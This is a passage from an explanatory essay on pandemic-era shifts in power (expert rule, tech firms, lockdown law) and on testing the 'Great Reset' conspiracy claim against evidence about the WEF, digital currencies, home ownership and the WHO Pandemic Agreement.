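These averages cannot rule out that the pandemic sped up an existing decline, as it may have sped up the growth of online shopping. But the largest known setbacks have other causes. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that the steepest falls of 2021 were in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, and had nothing to do with COVID. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in the economy-weighted average in 2025 mainly to the United States, where they see a rapid concentration of power in the presidency.

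### Support for rule by experts

In the first weeks of the crisis, many people wanted experts to take charge. Francesc Amat and colleagues surveyed the same panel of Spaniards shortly before the outbreak and again in late March 2020, under lockdown, and found that support for technocratic government had risen. In experiments within the survey, respondents also favoured strong leadership and were willing to give up some freedom to fight the virus.

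This preference persisted a year later. *The Great Reset*, a Cambridge University study by Roberto Foa and colleagues published in 2022, found higher support than before the pandemic for letting experts decide what is best for the country. About six in ten people agreed, in both Europe and the United States. Despite its title, the study is about public opinion, not the WEF's programme. Both surveys took place while the virus was still disrupting daily life, so they do not show whether the preference outlasted the disruption.

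American data on a related question suggest that some of the enthusiasm faded. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in October 2023 and 76% in October 2024. By then only about half wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. A person can easily trust scientists without wanting them to govern.

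Even where people wanted experts to rule, politicians in most countries signed the orders and could reject expert advice, as Trump and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro repeatedly did. Governments that said they were "following the science" sometimes obscured this by presenting a political choice as a technical one. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but deciding whether that is worth a fifth of a year's learning, the loss researchers measured among Dutch pupils, requires a value judgement. Voters can hold someone responsible for that judgement only if a politician admits to having made it.

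### Technology firms in public roles

Private companies also gained influence over public decisions, which is the main concern of the corporate-power critique. Naomi Klein made this case in a May 2020 article for The Intercept, calling the emerging agenda a "Screen New Deal". Her main example was New York, where Governor Andrew Cuomo had just asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, to lead a commission on the state's future after COVID, with a focus on telehealth, remote learning and broadband. Cuomo had also announced that the Gates Foundation would help rethink the state's schools.

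Klein's best evidence was that Schmidt had argued for much the same public spending on technology before the pandemic, on the grounds that America had to keep up with China. The pandemic provided a new reason for that spending, one that was harder to oppose while people were dying. She also objected that people with a financial stake in the solution were helping to define the problem.

Schmidt's commission could only advise, however, and most of what worried Klein has not happened. American pupils went back to classrooms, and the share of Medicare patients using telehealth has halved since 2020. Many critics of technology companies would also support broadband for poorer households.

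The exposure system is a better example of corporate power, because Apple and Google set terms for elected governments. Only public health authorities could use it, their apps could not collect location data, and the matching had to happen on the phone. France wanted a central database and asked Apple to relax the Bluetooth limits that hindered this, but Apple refused. France built its own app anyway, and it warned 14 people in its first three weeks. Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight, found that it often failed to detect iPhones, and switched to the companies' system in June 2020. In April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have let infected users upload a list of the places they had visited.

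In one sense this was technocracy by private engineers, because two firms that no voter could remove overruled ministers on a question of public health. Yet their rules limited what states could do, and hundreds of independent researchers had publicly warned governments against centralised tracing for the same reasons. A French voter might reasonably welcome the outcome and still dislike who decided it. COVID made visible a power the firms already had because nearly every smartphone ran their software.

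The clearest example of a crisis role becoming a lasting one is in health data contracts. In March 2020 the American data company Palantir began to organise COVID data for England's National Health Service for £1. A two-year contract worth £23 million followed that December. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to connect data across the health service. The cheap emergency work gave the company experience and contacts that its rivals lacked. The health service can respond that it held a competition for the large contract, that it controls the data, and that Palantir may use them only on its instructions. Those are real limits, but they do not remove the advantage Palantir gained from its earlier work.

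### The arguments over lockdown

Jonathan Sumption, a former judge of the UK's Supreme Court, made one of the best legal arguments against lockdown. He argued that ministers had used a 1984 public health act meant for infected people to confine the whole population, through regulations that Parliament often debated only after they were in force. The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2020 that the act was broad enough, but his point about scrutiny does not depend on that ruling. *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy* similarly concludes that many countries had unclear rules, arbitrary enforcement and weak oversight.

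Critics add that the people who advised governments counted some harms much better than others. Deaths from the virus appeared in a daily total, while lost schooling, loneliness and closed businesses became apparent more slowly. The Great Barrington Declaration, which three epidemiologists and health researchers wrote in October 2020, proposed protecting the old and sick while everyone else returned to normal life. Opponents replied that nobody knew how to shield vulnerable people while the virus spread freely, since many of them live with younger relatives or depend on carers.

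Defenders of emergency action argue that governments had to act quickly. If infections double every three days, a parliament that debates for two weeks faces about 25 times as many by the end. Defenders also argue that going out is not a purely private choice, since an infected person who does so puts others at risk. Inaction restricts freedom too, they argue, because a cancer patient may not dare to leave home during an uncontrolled outbreak. In the Israeli phone-tracking case, judge Hanan Melcer cited the precautionary principle, which lets the state act against a possible catastrophe before it has full evidence.

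Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, accepted part of the criticism while imposing the rules, calling them a "democratic imposition". According to *Limitations of democratic rights during the Covid-19 pandemic*, she told parliament in April 2020 that such restrictions were acceptable only if people could understand the reasons for them and were free to object.

Much of this disagreement comes from judging different stages of the pandemic. The need for speed is a persuasive argument for March 2020, when governments had days to decide and knew little. It is far weaker for a third or fourth renewal, by which time a parliament has had a year to write a proper law. Hayut reasoned this way in Israel, and Germany acted on the same reasoning, though late. In November 2020 its parliament listed the permitted measures in the infection law and required regulations to include a justification and,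 as a rule, expire after four weeks. The Constitutional Court later upheld the national curfews of spring 2021, partly because parliament had voted for them and set an end date.

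## Whether the evidence supports the "Great Reset" claim

People usually tell the plot version of the Great Reset as a story, which makes its gaps easy to miss. Written as an argument, it has four premises:

1. An influential body published a plan to remake the economy.
2. The pandemic brought large changes of the kind the plan describes.
3. That body or its allies caused or steered those changes.
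4. The result is a lasting loss of property and freedom.

The "Great Reset" claim needs four things to be true. The World Economic Forum (WEF) published a plan, and some large changes followed. But there is almost no evidence that the WEF caused those changes, and most of the predicted losses have not happened.

### The plan and the changes

Premise 1 is true. One can object that the programme was too vague for anyone to carry out, since it only listed reforms that governments might make. Believers can fairly reply that powerful people who share an aim can work out the details later.

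Premise 2 is partly true. The best evidence for it is the change in medical visits by phone and video and in remote work, which is still far above its pre-pandemic trend in the United States. Other changes don't fit the premise well. Online shopping is close to its pre-pandemic trend, German firms bought less advanced equipment than they would have without the crisis, and AI spread only after ChatGPT was released.

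Most of the lasting changes are also not the ones Schwab asked for. He wanted companies to serve workers and communities, and suggested ending fossil-fuel subsidies. Subsidies for using fossil fuels instead passed $1 trillion for the first time in 2022, according to the International Energy Agency, as governments shielded households from high energy prices.

Two policies match the programme much better and are the best starting point for arguing that the WEF got its way. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%. The EU also required member countries to spend at least 37% of their main recovery grants and loans on climate goals.

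### Whether the WEF caused the changes

#### Timing

The WEF launched the Great Reset programme on 3 June 2020. Most lockdowns had begun more than two months earlier, and remote work in the United States had already passed 60% of working days. The European Commission had proposed its recovery fund a week before the launch, and its climate strategy, the European Green Deal, dated from December 2019. Countries had been negotiating over corporate tax at the OECD for years. India's payment system, the plans for Brazil's, and the research behind ChatGPT also predated the pandemic.

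Believers reply that the planning began before the launch, and cite Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in October 2019. But its organisers recommended that countries keep travel and trade going in a severe pandemic, whereas governments closed their borders when COVID-19 spread.

The speed of the lockdowns is better evidence of coordination, since almost every country imposed strict rules within the same month. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues found in 2020 that rich countries tended to act once others in their region had, whatever the state of their own hospitals. This copying explains the speed without a coordinator. A government that locks down when its neighbours do is also harder to blame if the decision turns out badly.

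#### Direction

If the WEF and its partners had wanted these changes and had the power to impose them, they would probably have kept them in place. But schools reopened, China dropped its health codes and the EU let its COVID certificate expire. Some of the WEF's partners worked against remote work, the most durable change. BlackRock, whose chief executive, Larry Fink, is one of the WEF's two interim chairs, told its senior managers in 2025 to come to the office five days a week.

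It is possible that the planners wanted only some of the changes or lost control of the rest, but such a group would be much weaker than the one the "Great Reset" claim describes.

#### Mechanism

The WEF cannot pass laws, collect taxes or close shops, so it would have had to work through people who can. The most quoted evidence that it did so is a remark Schwab made in a 2017 talk at Harvard. He said he was proud that "we penetrate the cabinets" through the Young Global Leaders, a WEF programme for promising people under 40. He added that at least half of Justin Trudeau's cabinet belonged to the programme.

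This is a boast about access, and believers are right to find it unattractive. But membership did not produce a common policy. Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron had both been Young Global Leaders. As prime minister of New Zealand, Ardern closed the border and tried to eliminate the virus, while Macron's government in France let it circulate at a level hospitals could handle.

Official records of how governments made decisions are also evidence against central direction. The UK's public inquiry collected private messages and cabinet papers, and in November 2025 it judged the government's response "too little, too late". It found that the centre of government was chaotic and hesitated over the first lockdown. Ministers following a plan to use lockdowns would have had no reason to hesitate.

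Shareholder pressure is a more plausible channel of influence than government cabinets. BlackRock owns shares in most large companies and can vote against their directors. It supported about 47% of other shareholders' environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021, but only about 4% in the year to June 2024. Investors did put pressure on companies for a while, but the pressure weakened when politicians and clients objected, and it concerned climate reporting more than lockdowns.

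#### Why benefiting is not causing

Much of the case for premise 3 consists of lists of companies that gained from the pandemic. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

new odds of a plot = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there was a plot ÷ chance of the evidence if there was not)

Suppose the odds of a plot are 1 to 20. Amazon's profits were almost certain to rise once its competitors had to close, with or without a plot, so the rise leaves the odds at about 1 to 20. A genuine letter from 2019 telling a health minister when to order a lockdown would raise them. If such a letter were 40 times as likely with a plot as without one, the odds would become 2 to 1.

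Benefiting from an event can be a reason to investigate someone, but a fair investigation also has to consider who lost. BP and Mastercard supported the programme at its launch. In 2020 BP lost $20.3 billion as people drove and flew less, and Mastercard's revenue fell by 9%, largely because fewer people travelled abroad. The WEF also had to cancel its next annual meeting.

### The influence the WEF does have

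None of this means the WEF is powerless. In *Discreet Power*, Garsten and Sörbom describe four years of intermittent fieldwork, including visits to Davos in 2011, 2012 and 2013. They were not invited the first time, so they walked around the fence, talked their way into a pizzeria inside the compound and interviewed participants over lunch.

Researchers describe the World Economic Forum (WEF) as a fairly small organisation with about 600 employees, funded by about 1,000 large companies. It has no legal mandate, and they call its authority "fragile" because it depends on others continuing to recognise it. The WEF persuades people by offering status, exclusive company and a place to talk in confidence. One participant, who led an association of about 200 companies, told the researchers that the WEF distributes ideas and does not make decisions.

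But Garsten and Sörbom don't regard this influence as harmless. The WEF chooses whom to invite and which problems to discuss, and it exercises power "in ways that escape established democratic controls". Businesspeople made up 41% of participants in their sample of meetings, compared with 16% each for senior public officials and non-governmental organisations. A proposal that business leaders dislike is therefore likely to have fewer supporters at these meetings.

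Graz (2003), in *How Powerful are Transnational Elite Clubs?*, argues that this exclusivity strengthens the WEF by bringing powerful people together, but weakens it by separating them from the institutions that make binding decisions. Apart from private deals, an idea from Davos has an effect only if a public institution adopts it, and people outside the club can then oppose it. Graz found that many of the WEF's task forces had drifted apart, and one member complained of "too much ego". The WEF's showpiece was a proposal on internet access for poor countries, which one task force presented to a summit of leading economies in 2000.

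Scholars disagree about how much influence the WEF has. Graz quotes the political scientist Stephen Gill, who writes that such clubs "are not shadow governments of plutocrats" but places where elites get to know and influence each other. Another scholar he cites, Kees van der Pijl, calls the WEF "a true International of capital", in which business leaders debate and adjust their strategy for the whole world. Even this much stronger description is of a place where powerful people form a common view, and it doesn't imply that they can give governments orders.

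The WEF most clearly affected the pandemic through vaccines. It co-founded CEPI, a fund for developing vaccines against epidemic diseases, which launched at Davos in January 2017 with money from governments and foundations. Three years later, CEPI was among the first to pay for work on COVID vaccines, including Moderna's. So the WEF did help shape the response to COVID, through a public project with named donors. Elected governments then decided whether to require vaccination, and their decisions differed.

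### What happened to the predictions

Premise 4 is the easiest to check, because people who believed in the plot made predictions about property, money and national sovereignty.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Central banks will replace cash with digital money they can control | Few countries have introduced such money, and cash remains legal |
| People will lose their homes and own nothing | Ownership rates have hardly changed, but buying a first home is harder |
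| The WHO will take over national health policy | The Pandemic Agreement denies it that power and is not in force |
| Companies will have to put social and climate goals first | Many have weakened or dropped their commitments |

#### Digital currencies

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is electronic cash that a central bank issues. Critics fear that a government could use one to watch every purchase, block some, or make savings expire. A badly designed CBDC could allow all of this, so the worry is reasonable even if there is no plot.

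By 2025 only the Bahamas, Jamaica and Nigeria had fully launched a central bank digital currency (CBDC), and few people used them. China has the largest trial. The United States is moving away from CBDCs. PYMNTS's *US CBDC Ban Set to Become Law at Midnight* (2026) reported on 10 July that a four-year ban would take effect if a housing bill became law the next day.

Believers in the claim have a better case in the euro area. The European Central Bank (ECB) said in October 2025 that it could issue a digital euro in 2029 if EU lawmakers approved one. It has promised to keep issuing banknotes and says the digital euro would not be programmable. These remain promises until they are written into law, but so far nobody has lost the right to pay in cash because of a digital euro.

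#### Home ownership

Home ownership rates do not show an end to private property. About 65% of American households owned their home in both 2019 and 2025. In the EU, the share of people living in a home that their household owns fell from about 70% in 2019 to 68% in 2024.

Most owners bought their homes years ago, so these averages do not show how much harder buying has become for younger people. According to the National Association of Realtors, the typical first-time buyer in the United States was 33 in 2019 and 40 in 2025. By then, house prices had risen by about half since the start of the pandemic, and mortgage rates had roughly doubled. Cheap credit and government support in 2020 and 2021 contributed to the rise in prices, so pandemic policy is partly to blame. But rising prices also made existing owners richer, which would not be expected from a plan to abolish ownership.

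#### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. The text published by the WHO (2025) rules out lockdowns imposed by the organisation, which critics had warned it would allow. Under Article 22, the agreement gives the WHO no authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to make it "ban or accept travellers", require vaccination or impose a lockdown. Article 3 affirms the right of states to make their own laws.

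The enforcement provisions are weak too. Countries will report on how they carry out the agreement, but the mechanism that reviews their reports can make only non-binding recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if the countries involved agree, and after two years in the agreement, a country can withdraw by giving a year's notice.

Critics can reasonably examine one clause, which lets members make a technical or procedural annex binding on every country that does not object in writing within six months. A government that missed the deadline could take on a duty without a vote in its parliament. However, the clause covers only scientific, technical and administrative matters, and a country can opt out with a single letter.

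The agreement is not in force, and national governments have plainly kept the power to refuse it. Countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications. *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (Ananthan, 2026) reports that countries set the annex aside in 2025 because it was so contentious. They then missed their next deadline. *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (WHO, 2026) records the decision in May to keep negotiating, and *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gives the target as of November as May 2027. The United States left the WHO altogether in January 2026.

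#### Corporate commitments

In August 2019, before the pandemic, the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement promising to serve all their stakeholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita later examined the documents of more than 100 of these companies. They found that the companies had generally not changed their rules to give stakeholders more weight, and concluded that the statement was mostly for show.

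Climate promises were more specific, but many did not last either. BP said in 2020 that it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023, then dropped it in 2025 and raised its spending on oil and gas. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, closed in October 2025 after the largest American banks left. Many companies still have climate targets, and the EU still has climate laws. But if the WEF had the power over companies that the plot requires, its own partners would have found it harder to abandon these promises.

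#### The WEF after Schwab

Schwab stepped down in April 2025 during an investigation into alleged misconduct. Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026) reports that the WEF later cleared him of material wrongdoing. In February 2026, the WEF's chief executive resigned over his links to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

On 4 December the WEF chose Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, as its next chair. The board's vote was unanimous, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). She is due to start in the second half of March 2027, subject to a review by the ECB's ethics committee. Until then Fink and André Hoffmann, the vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, will continue to share the role.

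Lagarde has championed the digital euro and has been a WEF trustee for years, an overlap that believers in the "Great Reset" claim will notice. It illustrates how easily the same people move between public office and private organizations, but it does not give the WEF a vote on the digital euro, which needs the approval of EU lawmakers. Lagarde will also have left the ECB before she takes the new job.

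### How the other versions fare

The Great Reset programme was real, but it mostly failed. Governments passed some policies that fit it, such as the minimum tax and the EU's climate spending, but these came from negotiations and strategies that were already under way. The WEF may have made them slightly easier to agree on by giving leaders a place to discuss them. Nobody has shown that a major government adopted a policy because it was part of the Great Reset.

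The forecast had mixed success. Schwab and Malleret were right that the largest technology companies would become more powerful and that governments would spend more, though the AI boom and the war in Ukraine also contributed. They were also right about office buildings in expensive cities, many of which lost much of their value. They wrongly expected a long fall in house prices in those cities and a lasting loss of low-paid jobs in the United States. Many economists made similar predictions in 2020, so the successes don't suggest inside knowledge.

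The evidence best supports the corporate-power critique, which requires only that firms gained influence that voters could not easily check. Apple and Google's terms for contact-tracing apps, Palantir's path to a large health contract and Garsten and Sörbom's fieldwork all provide some evidence of this. The abandoned climate promises are evidence against the plot, but they support Naomi Klein's view that the WEF's themes let companies appear to reform without binding themselves to anything.

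Parts of the critique are still too strong. Klein argued that such themes reduce the pressure on governments to regulate, but in 2022 the EU passed the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology firms treat competitors and users. The companies' power also rests mainly on products that billions of people use, and they would have had most of it without COVID or Davos.

### Whether the plot version can be tested

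Some believers treat a failed prediction as a sign that the planners have delayed the plan or hidden it better. By this reasoning, the plot is working if cash disappears, and the planners are waiting if it survives. Because the claim then fits any outcome, no observation can be evidence for or against it.

Suppose someone puts the chance of a plot at 20% and thinks there is an even chance that a major Western country will introduce a CBDC by 2026. If seeing one introduced would raise their estimate to 30%, seeing none by then must lower it to 10%, because the two outcomes are equally likely and the estimates must average 20%. Someone whose estimate would rise in both cases is making an arithmetic mistake, whether or not there is a plot.

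Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for a lack of documents when the claim is modest. Graz points out that elite clubs work through informal conversations, which rarely leave a record linking them to a later political decision. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a conversation at Davos influenced a minister, but much stronger evidence against a plot to direct lockdowns around the world, because so many people would have had to know about it.

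The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula in 2016 for how quickly secrets come out:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, *t* is the number of years and *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. Grimes's lowest estimate of *p* was about four in a million. Over six years, a secret that 100 people share has a 0.2% chance of coming out. With 100,000 people, the chance is 86%. Grimes based *p* on a few conspiracies that became public, so it is probably too high for conspiracies in general. The formula still shows that the more people an alleged plot involves, the more likely it is to be exposed.

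People inside the WEF have been willing to report alleged wrongdoing. In 2025, whistleblowers' allegations about its finances and working conditions led to the investigation of Schwab. None of the public allegations was about planning a pandemic.

Specific versions of the claim can be tested if believers say in advance what would prove them wrong. The slogan about owning nothing is easier to test than most because the WEF's video tied it to 2030. For it to come true in the United States, home ownership would have to fall from about 65% to nearly zero in four years.
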